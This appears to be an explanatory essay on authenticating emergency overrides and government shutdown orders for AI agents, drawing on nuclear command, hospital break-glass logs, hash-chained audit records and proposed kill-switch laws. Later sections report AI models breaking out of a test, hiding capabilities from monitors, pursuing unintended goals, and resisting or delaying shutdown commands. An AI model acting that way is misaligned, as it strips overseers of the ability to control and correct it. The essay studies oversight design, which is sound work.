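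The US president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, after proving their identity with codes on a card, according to *Defense Primer* (Woolf, 2021), a briefing for Congress. The officers who receive the order check that it is authentic, but not whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how a launch officer could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him (Rosenbaum, *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age*, 2011).

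People who fear a false refusal may also quietly disable the check. Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Air Force had set the Minuteman unlock code to eight zeros for years, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. Whether or not Blair is right, managers of an AI override face the same temptation, and a shared PIN on a sticky note would also defeat the check.

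The nuclear precedent supports strict identity checks on overrides that loosen a system's limits, because a weapon that receives no valid order stays locked. Likewise, the firm's agents would keep their old spending limit if nobody could confirm the director's order. The precedent gives little support for strict checks on orders to stop a running system, since a failed check would leave it running. The military also pays for vetted crews on duty around the clock, which a purchasing firm with one night operator cannot match.

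### What a valid signature does not prove

The main objection to the strict view is that a signature proves only that someone used a key, not that the key's owner was there, acted freely or understood the order. Fernandez proves that nobody can forge or alter a signed decision without the private key. This is weaker than the theorem Fernandez states, that nobody can deny a decision they have signed. A director who says "that wasn't me" may be telling the truth, because a thief, a deputy with a borrowed device or malicious software on the director's laptop could have produced the signature. Fernandez accepts part of this, and treats stolen keys as outside the protocol's scope.

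Firms can get better evidence that the authorized person is present. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, requires a biometric check for critical policy changes, with the person physically at the device. The agents' owner can freeze any of them at any time, and a freeze survives restarts. A fingerprint check on the device makes a borrowed key much less useful, but it does not help if someone is threatening the director. To guard against threats, a firm could use a duress code like those in burglar alarms, a second PIN that appears to work normally but silently alerts a colleague. Requiring the second approver to be in another building also helps, because an attacker would have to threaten people in two places.

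It is harder to verify that signers understand what they are approving, and several honest signers can be deceived at once. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea. Bybit required several people to approve transfers from the wallet that was robbed. The thieves had altered the web page the approvers used so that it showed a routine transfer while the approvers' devices signed an order handing over control of the wallet. The right people used genuine keys, but they all relied on the same altered page, which is the shared weakness in the table above.

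One defence is to show the order on the signing device in words the signer can check, such as "Raise the daily limit of 20 agents from $1,000 to $3,000 until 06:00." AgentCity's structured statements make this possible, because a device can display named fields more usefully than a string of code. The second approver should also have to learn about the emergency independently, for example by looking at the agents' orders or calling the flooded supplier, because a signature given only because the director phoned to ask for it mostly shows trust in the director.

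Even then, someone with a clever enough story can deceive two careful people, so the firm should limit what a valid signature can authorize. If the director's narrow order turns out to be a mistake, the 20 agents can overspend by at most $40,000 before it expires. Version B, as it arrived at 03:10, had no such limit, so the firm would do better to make that order impossible to give, whoever signs it.

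## The case for acting at once and checking the record afterwards

A firm may one day need to give an order that it has made impossible to give. The login service may be down, the director's hardware key may be lost, or the emergency may be one that nobody foresaw. The usual answer is break-glass access, which lets someone skip the normal approvals in an emergency, alerts other people at once, and requires a review afterwards. The name comes from fire alarms behind a small pane of glass, which anyone could break, but not secretly.

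Supporters of this approach agree with the security engineer that it matters who gave an order and why, but they would find out afterwards. Checking first delays every honest invoker as well as the occasional impostor. Reviewers can take their time over a later check without delaying anyone, and the prospect of a review should discourage abuse. At 03:10, the operator would carry out the order, wake a second manager, and leave the question of who sent it until morning. This works only if somebody examines the record and can use it to trace the order to a person.

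### Breaking the glass in hospitals and cloud services

Hospitals have the best-documented experience with break-glass access. If a patient arrives unconscious and the records system shows no link between the patient and the doctor on duty, the system blocks access to the file. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), argues that clinicians must be able to bypass such a block, because medical care is too unpredictable for strict access rules and information matters more than privacy in a crisis. Hystad's *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (2014), a study of access to patient records in Norway, points out that hospitals grant access when in doubt, whereas most safety-critical systems deny it.

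The US health-privacy rule *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*, published in the eCFR, requires hospitals to give each user a unique name or number and to have a procedure for obtaining necessary records in an emergency. Hospitals must also record and examine activity in their systems, and verify that anyone seeking access "is the one claimed." The rule makes no exception to this verification requirement for emergencies. According to the American Medical Association (AMA), users of a typical system must authenticate again and enter a specific reason before a restricted file opens, and compliance staff monitor each access.

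Hospitals therefore relax authorization much more than authentication. A doctor who breaks the glass has already logged in under their own name, so the hospital has to trust only that they need the file. With the 03:10 message, the operator would also have to trust that the sender was the person named. The hospital precedent supports letting a known employee exceed their usual authority and answer for it later, but not obeying someone whose identity has not been verified.

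Companies that run their systems in the cloud need break-glass access mostly because the identity system can fail. Microsoft gives several examples in its guidance for Entra ID, its login and permissions service. A phone outage can stop administrators from receiving their login codes, the last administrator may have left the company, or every administrator role may need an approval that nobody is left to give. Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts with the highest administrator role permanently active. These accounts should use a different login method from the everyday ones, and staff should keep their hardware keys in fireproof safes in separate places. Every login should trigger an alert, and a team should then establish whether it was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and check what the person did. Microsoft also recommends testing the accounts at least every 90 days.

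*Implement break-glass procedures*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), similarly recommends hardware-based login for emergency roles and an alarm whenever someone uses them. AWS's guidance for AI agents, *Implement break-glass operational runbooks*, covers the written instructions staff follow to take over when agents fail. It recommends keeping copies offline, because staff cannot read a runbook stored on a system that is down. It also recommends that staff walk through the steps every quarter and carry them out in a test environment twice a year.

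The AWS runbook would list the credentials that staff need and the people to call, but the guidance includes no step for confirming who invoked the procedure. It partly makes up for this with triggers agreed in advance, such as an agent error rate above 50 per cent for 15 minutes. An operator who can see that error rate has grounds to take over from the agents, whoever sent the message. This kind of trigger suits version A but would not justify version B, because a high error rate is no reason to let the agents spend more.

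### What hospital access logs show

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital records system. Staff used access exceptions so often, and in so many departments, that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. Many users picked a preset reason or typed an uninformative one, which, together with the size of the log, made auditing for misuse infeasible. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a Norwegian study, possibly the same one, in which 12,298 staff, about 45 per cent of all users, had authorized themselves to open about half of 100,000 patient records.

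Norwegian systems allow two kinds of exception to their access rules. A general route covers legitimate work that the rules failed to anticipate, such as answering a question from a patient's relative, and a separate route covers emergencies. In one month at eight hospitals that Rostad studied, staff used the general route 54,096 times, for 17 per cent of all record openings, and the emergency route 67 times. Hystad counted 33,577 exceptions at the Sørlandet hospitals in August and September 2013, of which 180, about one in 187, were emergencies. Staff rarely used the emergency route because they had an easier one for other legitimate work.

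The reasons in the log were not reliable either. The largest category at Sørlandet, with 10,031 openings, was "internal control/quality assurance". In Hystad's survey, staff ranked the ease of choosing a wrong reason third among ten problems with the system. Hystad also cites an earlier study at Rikshospitalet in Oslo, which found that a third of the heaviest users of exceptions did not consciously choose the reason they gave.

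These counts do not show how much of the use was justified. Australian auditors came closer to measuring that in My Health Record, the national system. Its emergency function overrides a patient's access code, as *My Health Record Emergency Access Summary Assessment Report*, from the country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, explains. When the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined the system in 2019, emergency use had risen from 80 instances in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, and staff had used the function as intended in only 8.2 per cent of instances, according to PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk*. The other uses were not necessarily snooping, since a clinician may have used the function on a record with no code to override. But the responsible agency could not be sure, because it did not have sufficient arrangements for checking, as GovTech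 Review's *My Health Record expansion "largely effective"* reported. Volume does not explain this failure, since someone could have looked into 205 cases a month.

The volume of log records makes checking them afterwards difficult in large hospitals. Fabbri and LeFevre (2011) report in *Explanation-Based Auditing* that the University of Michigan Health System collected more than four million in one week. Hospitals commonly looked at their logs only after a complaint or when the patient was prominent. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a Norwegian simulation, concluded that a large hospital could not review all its exceptions and that reviewing even a few per cent would be a very large job.

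Software can reduce the number of accesses that people have to check. Fabbri and LeFevre's method searches the hospital's data for an explanation of each access, such as an appointment, and leaves the unexplained ones for people to examine. Such explanations covered more than 94 per cent of accesses, according to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026). If the same share held for four million entries a week, up to 240,000 would still lack an explanation. In an Oslo pilot that Hystad describes, software compared about 7.3 million record openings with eight suspicious patterns and gave 150 of them an especially high score. Managers followed up 29. That number is manageable, but it doesn't show how much misuse the software missed.

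Denmark also enlists patients to check who has opened their records. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* describes letters sent to citizens when a doctor who is not treating them has opened their record. Auditors also check a random sample of the log twice a year and find a small number of abuses every year, a few of which end in a court sentence. Patients know at once whether they have seen a particular doctor, while an auditor would have to work it out. The purchasing firm could similarly notify the manager whose budget an override affects.

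Some evidence suggests that quick follow-up changes behaviour. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees of a large US medical centre whom its monitoring system had flagged for opening records without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them a warning the same night and sent the other 225 nothing. Over the seven-month study, 2 per cent of those warned did it again, compared with 40 per cent of the others. The centre postponed all discipline until the trial ended, so the difference came from the email alone.

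The effect is large, but the paper calls the trial nonrandomized while describing a random selection, and one of the researchers works for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to records. Nearly all the repeat offences in the group without warnings involved the same patient as the first offence, so the email mainly stopped people from returning to a file. The employees were using their own logins. A warning to the director's account would tell the real director that someone was using it, but it would not deter an impostor.

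Review can also deter people from doing what they should. Hystad cites two Norwegian surveys. In one, 5.1 per cent of 395 health workers had at least once not read information they should have read, because the log would show that they had opened it. In the other, 14.7 per cent of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital at least partly agreed that logging had stopped them from reading such information. Yet 17.6 per cent of the first group and 13.6 per cent of the second admitted reading records without a professional reason. A night operator who fears the morning review may likewise hesitate to stop the agents, so the firm should make clear that it will not penalise an honest but needless pause.

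A firm with 200 agents should have a handful of overrides a month at most, and one manager can review them all. It could still repeat the hospitals' mistake by setting normal limits so tight that staff use emergency access for routine work. Rostad and Edsberg recommended using the logged reasons to find out which everyday needs normal access did not cover. If the director uses emergency access at the end of every month to pay large invoices, the firm should change the limit.

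### When the log names an account instead of a person

Microsoft advises companies not to tie an emergency account to any one employee, and to keep its hardware key where several administrators can get it. This keeps the account usable if someone leaves or loses a phone. But the log will then record only that the account "Emergency-1" signed in at 03:14. The use of the key is excellent evidence that nobody logged in with a stolen password, but it doesn't identify which administrator used it.

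As an alternative, Microsoft suggests individual emergency accounts, which make administrators more accountable and let them work remotely. The purchasing firm could give one to each of its five key-holders and keep a single shared account as a last resort. For the shared account, the firm needs another source of evidence about who used it, such as a safe with a separate code for each person or a camera by the door. Another guide, Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, recommends storing the credentials so that retrieving them requires authorization from more than one person, which also provides a witness. Reviewers should collect this evidence quickly, because many cameras overwrite their recordings within weeks.

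A form that asks for the user's name does not solve the problem, because an impostor will type the director's name. It may make things worse, because months later an investigator who sees "duty director" in a column headed "Authorized by" may take it for an established fact. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list traceable identity and auditability as separate principles for managing AI agents, and a firm can satisfy the auditability principle without being able to trace who acted.

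An override record should therefore separate what the invoker claimed from what anyone checked. The table shows how the firm might record version A, using NIST's levels for strength of evidence.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claimed name | Duty director, from the display name in the chat |
| Evidence and its strength | Chat login only, level 1; no answer at 03:12 on the director's listed number |
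| Command | Stop all 200 agents |
| Reason given | "Emergency", without details |
| Person who carried it out | Night operator, level 3 login to the console |
| Time | Received 03:10, carried out 03:13 |
| Effect | 180 purchasing agents paused, 20 fraud-screening agents left running, 3 payments completed after the pause |
| Reviewer and finding | Head of finance, 09:30: director did not send the message; operator acted properly |

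The unanswered call belongs in the record because it shows that the operator tried to check. The command and the effect need separate fields because they often differ, as they do here. The signed receipts from He and Yu's broker also give the start and end times of each change and, where available, a digital fingerprint of the system's state afterwards. A reviewer can use that fingerprint to test whether the recorded effect is accurate.

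Someone other than the invoker or the operator should review overrides, which should be easy to find among the agents' routine log entries. HL7, which publishes standards for health records, specifies a separate audit trigger for emergency "break-glass" access. An AI log could mark overrides the same way.

### A log that reveals tampering

The health audit log specification from ASTM, a standards organisation, refers to the need for a "self-authenticating record" that can verify its own accuracy and integrity. Of the two, software can verify integrity quite well. It can keep a tamper-evident log, which makes later changes detectable, usually with a hash chain.

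A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, which serves as its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly construct a second text that has the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before. If H is the hash function and E1, E2 and E3 are the texts of three entries, the fingerprints are:

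F1 = H(E1)
F2 = H(E2, F1)
F3 = H(E3, F2)

Suppose the log from another night at the firm contains three entries. The fingerprints in the table are invented and have four characters, while SHA-256, a common hash function, produces fingerprints of 64 characters.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 03:10, emergency declared in the chat | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 03:25, Silva raised the spending limit | 7c1e | a94b |
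| 3 | 03:40, agents paid $38,000 to a new supplier | a94b | 52d0 |

The next morning, Silva edits entry 2 to name a colleague, Berg. Anyone who recalculates the fingerprint of entry 2 now gets e3f8 instead of a94b, which exposes the change. Silva can replace a94b with e3f8 in entry 2, but entry 3 still contains a94b as the previous fingerprint. If Silva replaces it there too, the fingerprint of entry 3 changes from 52d0 to 1b67. Once Silva updates that as well, the whole chain is consistent again, because there is no fourth entry.

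With the chain alone, a forger therefore only has to recalculate everything after the altered entry, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. To prevent this, the firm should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where the forger cannot reach it. If the firm's software sent 52d0 to an outside auditor at 03:41, the auditor can prove that Silva's version ends in the wrong fingerprint. The auditor does not need to see the log, so the firm reveals nothing about its business. The copy also exposes the deletion of entry 3, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. But if the firm sends a fingerprint only once a day, Silva has up to a day to rewrite the latest entries undetected, so every override should trigger a copy immediately.

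If the logging program also signs each entry with a private key, Silva cannot produce convincing replacements without that key, even before the next copy goes out. An insider who can use the key could still rebuild the log, as with Fernandez's linked records, so the firm needs the outside copy as well. The program's signature shows only that the program wrote the entry. To connect the order to a person, the record would need the invoker's own signature on the command.

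A hash chain can't show whether an entry was true when it was written. If Silva had used the shared emergency account at 03:25 and typed "Berg" in the name field, entry 2 would have contained the wrong name from the start. Every fingerprint would still match, and so would the auditor's copy. An investigator who trusts the mathematics may then be slower to doubt the name. The chain also can't reveal an event that was never logged. An administrator might switch off logging before acting, so the program should also write a routine entry every minute, and a gap should trigger an alert.

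### The EU AI Act's logging duties

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, but it rarely requires them to identify people. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help suppliers and the organisations that use the systems monitor how they work. Article 19 requires suppliers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on organisations that use the systems.

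Article 12 requires the log to identify the people involved only for remote biometric identification systems, such as cameras that compare faces in a crowd with a watchlist. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Article 14(5) generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it does not extend this requirement to stopping the system. For other high-risk systems, a log could meet the express terms of Article 12 by recording an override without naming the person who invoked it.

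The firm's purchasing agents would probably not count as high-risk, since that category mainly covers safety-related products and sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. If so, the firm could choose whether to keep a detailed override record.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to high-risk uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to 2 December 2027 at the latest and the second to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A company with a high-risk system can find the date that binds it in the amended text.

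### Acts that no review can undo

If an impostor gets version B through, the firm may have a complete record of its losses by morning, but a review cannot recover money that has already left the country. Opponents of break-glass access therefore argue that it protects the firm only against people who fear the consequences, and that a thief on another continent has no such fear.

Hospitals also accept irreversible harm when they let a doctor break the glass, since nobody can unread a medical file. They do so because the patient may die if the doctor has to wait, while a wrongful look usually exposes one person's records. The harm from delay therefore matters as much as whether the act can be reversed. In version B, waiting for proof would harm the purchasing firm far less than obeying an impostor, so by the hospitals' reasoning it should wait.

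Break-glass access is easier to defend when its scope is small. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes an emergency override for health records that requires verified evidence of an emergency and releases only the records relevant to it. The firm could require confirmation that the supplier's warehouse has flooded before raising any limit. Evidence about the emergency can partly replace evidence about the person invoking the override, because whether the warehouse has flooded doesn't depend on who reports it. This protects less well against an insider who can cause an emergency or fake the signs of one.

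The firm can also cap the rate of loss. Suppose emergency access lets the agents spend an extra $5,000 in total every 15 minutes. If a colleague responds to the alert and cancels the override within half an hour, an impostor gains at most $10,000. If nobody looks until 09:10, six hours later, the impostor could gain up to $120,000. The log is identical in both cases, so the saving comes entirely from the alert. The alert therefore has to reach someone who is awake and can cancel the override without asking permission. Better still, the override could expire after 30 minutes unless a second person confirms it, which would limit the loss to $10,000 even if nobody responded to the alert.

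Emergency accounts are themselves a target. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) criticises giving them permanent powers and attributes a breach at Microsoft to an attacker who used an account with this kind of elevated access. It proposes emergency accounts that can only request temporary access, which several people must approve. Microsoft recommends permanent powers because the approval system may itself have failed.

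For AI overrides, the choice should depend on what the account can do. An account that can only pause the agents can safely have permanent powers, but one that can raise the spending limit should need a second person's approval, even if that means waiting for someone to repair the approval system. Microsoft's highest administrator role is far too broad for either purpose, and a firm should reserve it for restoring the login service.

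The firm can sometimes make an irreversible act reversible by splitting it into two steps. After the flood, the director could use emergency access to let the agents place larger orders, while the payment program held every payment above the old limit until a reviewer released it at nine. Suppliers who ship before they are paid could start loading at once, and if the order turned out to be forged, the firm could cancel most of it before any money left the account.

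## The case for shutdown orders from government, and how a company would know they are genuine

The purchasing firm can decide for itself whom to obey, because a wrong decision mostly costs the firm its own money. But if one of the most powerful AI models attacks other companies' computers, outsiders suffer much of the harm, while the model's developer would lose revenue and customers by switching it off. Supporters of government shutdown orders conclude that a developer should not be the sole judge of when to stop its own system.

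Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of a test in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The bill's backers argue that AI systems can "go rogue", according to *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece opposing the bill. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has also complained that federal policy leaves oversight to those who need overseeing.

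Newsom appointed Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich as advisers on the subject. Goldman identified two hard questions in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026): who verifies a developer's safety claims, and whether anyone can reliably shut a model down. Hadfield called independent oversight urgent. Their statements are more about independent checking than about orders from officials, but the report they advised on recommends both.

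Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts part of the argument even though his company would have to obey such orders. He wrote in a June 2026 essay that government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein (2026) quotes the essay in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* and notes that Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions."

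Critics doubt that such protection will work. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026) warns that fear of AI catastrophe could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), published in Lawfare, objects that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified.

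Identity checks do nothing about this fear, because an official who shuts down a model to punish a political opponent is still a genuine official, and any signature on the order will be genuine too. Only limits on the power itself, and courts willing to enforce them, can help. But once companies must obey government shutdown orders, criminals and hostile states also have a reason to forge them, and identity checks can reduce that danger.

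### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

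The Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. One kind occurs when a model does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other kinds require no damage. They include a model hiding a capability from a monitoring system, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. Events during structured testing do not count, but it is somewhat unclear whether that exclusion covers a model that breaks out of a test.

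Few companies would be covered. A company must offer others a model that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year. The department would update these definitions annually. The purchasing firm would be far too small, but the company that supplies its agents' model might well be covered.

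A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. An order could require any of these steps, as long as it was proportionate to the incident. The company would then have to do the following as soon as practicable:

- preserve the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the model, and its operating data;
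- tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them;
- confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.

The department would verify this by an audit, an on-site inspection or another forensic method, and report to Congress. A company that disagreed could petition the Secretary within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. The fine for disobeying could reach $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. Before imposing a fine, the department would have to offer a hearing and consider whether the company had acted in good faith.

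The bill as introduced does not specify how the Secretary would deliver an order, or how a company could check that it was genuine. The required confirmation comes closest to a check. If the company sends it using contact details it already had, the department will learn of any forged order, but only after the model is off. The contents of an order also provide some evidence. Because the bill requires companies to preserve the weights, staff should be very suspicious of a message telling them to delete the weights or send them to an official for safekeeping.

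The fine could push some companies to obey doubtful orders. Suppose a company cannot check an order and must either shut down for a day or refuse for a day. At the bill's revenue threshold, it earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology. Obeying costs it that revenue, while refusing risks a $20 million fine if the order is genuine. On these figures, the company saves money on average by obeying any order it thinks has more than about a 7 per cent chance of being genuine.

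The largest developers have the opposite incentive. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its models loses more than $20 million each day they are shut down, so the fine alone would not give it a financial reason to obey even an order it knew was genuine. This calculation leaves out lawsuits, reputation, customers' losses and the harm from the incident itself. A ten-minute check would cost a company of either size much less than a mistaken day-long shutdown, so the lack of a procedure for checking orders is a serious omission.

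### When a system refuses an unverified order

Covered incidents in the House bill include "sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down" a model. This plainly covers a model that resists being switched off. It might also cover a model that receives a genuine shutdown command as text, cannot tell who sent it, and refuses to comply until somebody confirms it. The model would have the same evidence if the command were forged, in which case the command would presumably not be lawful and refusing would be right. If refusing the genuine command counts as interference, the company would have to report an incident within 15 days, and the Secretary would have grounds for an emergency order.

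The bill does not define "lawful", and it does not limit this clause to government instructions or to interference by a model. The clause might therefore cover a night operator who delays an instruction from the company's own duty manager for ten minutes to make a phone call. A developer could avoid the problem by training its models to stop for anyone who asks, but then any stranger able to message a model could stop it.

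As with the purchasing agents, it would be safer for staff, rather than the model, to check the order and then cut off the model's computing power or access. The staff would still need legal protection for the minutes they spend checking. Congress could say in the law that a short delay does not count as interference if the company follows a verification procedure agreed with the department in advance. The bill excuses minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days, but it is unclear whether that would cover a deliberate pause to verify an order.

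The bill also sets no expiry date for an order, and the only ways it describes to lift one are the petition and the court review. An impostor could wait for a genuine shutdown and then forge the notice ending it, much like the false all-clear at 03:25, so that notice needs stronger proof of identity than the original order.

### What is law and what is still a proposal

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), links to two other federal bills, S. 5417 in the Senate and one from Representative Thomas Kean, as proposals to require kill switches. It adds that some proposals would also let officials order that the switches be used. In November 2026 three House members released an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, which includes emergency authority to stop dangerous models.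 *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, from the trade blog Bureau of AI, points out that neither this outline nor California's plan, as summarised, specifies what evidence would justify using the power.

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, asked a state agency for recommendations by 16 November. One topic was a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation testing the switch on an ongoing basis. The order does not give anyone the power to shut down a model. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that it revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

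Under the recommendations described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), developers would need independently verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The published list of proposals gives this power to "the state" but does not specify which official would sign an order or how the state would serve it. The governor-elect has promised to begin working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

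| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Power to order a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the House of Representatives | Secretary of Homeland Security, after a covered incident |
| SAFE AI Act | Published outline | Emergency authority over models that pose a serious and immediate danger |
| California's executive order | In force | None |
| California's recommendations | Proposal | "The state", in an emergency |
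| Federal export controls | In force | Commerce Department can require a licence for foreign access, though its power over remote use is disputed |

If both Congress and California act, a developer in San Francisco could receive genuine orders from two governments, each in its own format. A forger would imitate whichever format the company knew less well. California's plan for independent testing could help if the testers examined how orders arrive as well as the shutdown switch. They could send a company a genuine practice order and a forgery, then record how long staff took to accept the genuine one and whether they caught the forgery.

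### The directive of 12 June 2026

The US government had already taken two AI models offline without any of these new laws. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it to Amodei. The letter told the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models, for all foreign nationals, including those it employed.

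The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide within hours.

CEPA, a think tank, reports that there was no warning or transition period. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) mentions no deadline. It describes a letter that gave no specific details of the government's concern, and says the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of a narrow way around one model's safeguards. Rozenshtein summarises a different account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

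The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department allowed a limited group of vetted users back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

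Anthropic's statement does not describe how the company verified the letter. If Sacks is right, the company may hardly have needed to, because the two sides were already arguing about the same flaw. A forger would have had to know about a private dispute and send the letter at a plausible moment. A company that had never discussed the matter with the department would not have had this evidence that the letter was genuine.

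The order clearly came from the department, but it was unclear whether the department had the legal authority to issue it. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without the usual public consultation. But export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use software running on American servers, and in January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. Anthropic chose to obey and negotiate instead of going to court.

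Supporters of government shutdown orders can cite this case as evidence that officials can get a powerful model switched off within hours, over its developer's objections, but it also gives critics grounds to suspect favouritism. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, and that the Secretary of Defense, who was already in a dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch whenever a vulnerability surfaces, "regardless of who makes the claim." Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted, standardized process for assessing such risks.

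Secrecy also helps forgers, because other developers cannot learn what a genuine order looks like. The department could publish the standard form of its orders and a contact for checking them without revealing anything about a particular threat. CEPA says the June shutdown hurt people who were using the models to defend computer systems, so an attacker might well want to forge an order to have the defenders' model switched off first.

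### Criminals who posed as police

The closest evidence on forged official orders comes from requests for user data. US law lets a technology company give the police a customer's data without a court order if the company believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The police send an emergency data request, and the company's staff decide whether to answer it, knowing that someone could die if they delay.

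In 2021 hackers exploited this by posing as police officers to obtain customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from Apple and Meta, as news reports revealed the following year. They sent the forged requests from compromised police email accounts, so checking the sender's address would not have exposed the forgery.

In November 2024 the FBI warned companies that criminals were using hacked US and foreign government email accounts for such requests, and selling access to them on criminal forums. The FBI said the criminals rely on urgency to cut short the company's review. It advised staff to look for doctored signatures and logos, and for legal citations that do not fit the country the request supposedly comes from, and to contact the sender and the agency if anything seemed wrong.

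In 2025 WIRED reported another such fraud, in which a hacker obtained a customer's home address from Charter Communications, a US cable company. The hacker used an internet domain that resembled a Florida sheriff's office's and did not need to break into a police account.

Shutdown orders should be easier to authenticate than police requests for user data. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, and no company can know the staff and email habits of them all. A federal shutdown order would come from one or two departments, which could agree with each developer beforehand on how to verify it. A mistaken shutdown is also usually easier to reverse than a disclosure of someone's address. But staff who handle data requests see many of them and learn what is normal, while a developer's night staff might receive one shutdown order in their careers, so they would need drills.

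### Calling back, and knowing whom to call

The standard remedy is to call the department back on a number from a list the company made before the emergency. The employee who receives the order does not reply to the message or use any phone number in it, and asks for the duty officer when calling. The officer, not the employee, should then state the order's reference number, the model concerned and the required action. If the employee reads these details out, a busy officer may agree without checking them, and an attacker's changes to a genuine order could go unnoticed.

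Calling the department to confirm an order works because someone who has broken into an official's email account usually cannot answer the department's telephone. An incoming call is much weaker evidence, since the caller can fake the number on the display.

Call-backs fail if nobody answers. The June letter arrived early on a Friday evening, when many office switchboards are closed. The department would need a desk staffed around the clock, and the duty officer would have to know about every order, including secret ones. An attacker could also jam the line to delay a genuine order. The department should also sign its orders digitally and give companies the public key in advance. Company staff would normally check the signature, and call only if that check failed. For an order to restart a model or lift a restriction, they should check the signature and call.

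A company can act while it checks that an order is genuine. The House bill asks the department to consider milder measures than a full shutdown, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its capabilities. A developer could take one of these steps immediately and go further when the department confirms the order. Monitoring data that shows the model breaking into another company's computers would justify a stop by itself, like the error-rate trigger in the AWS runbook.

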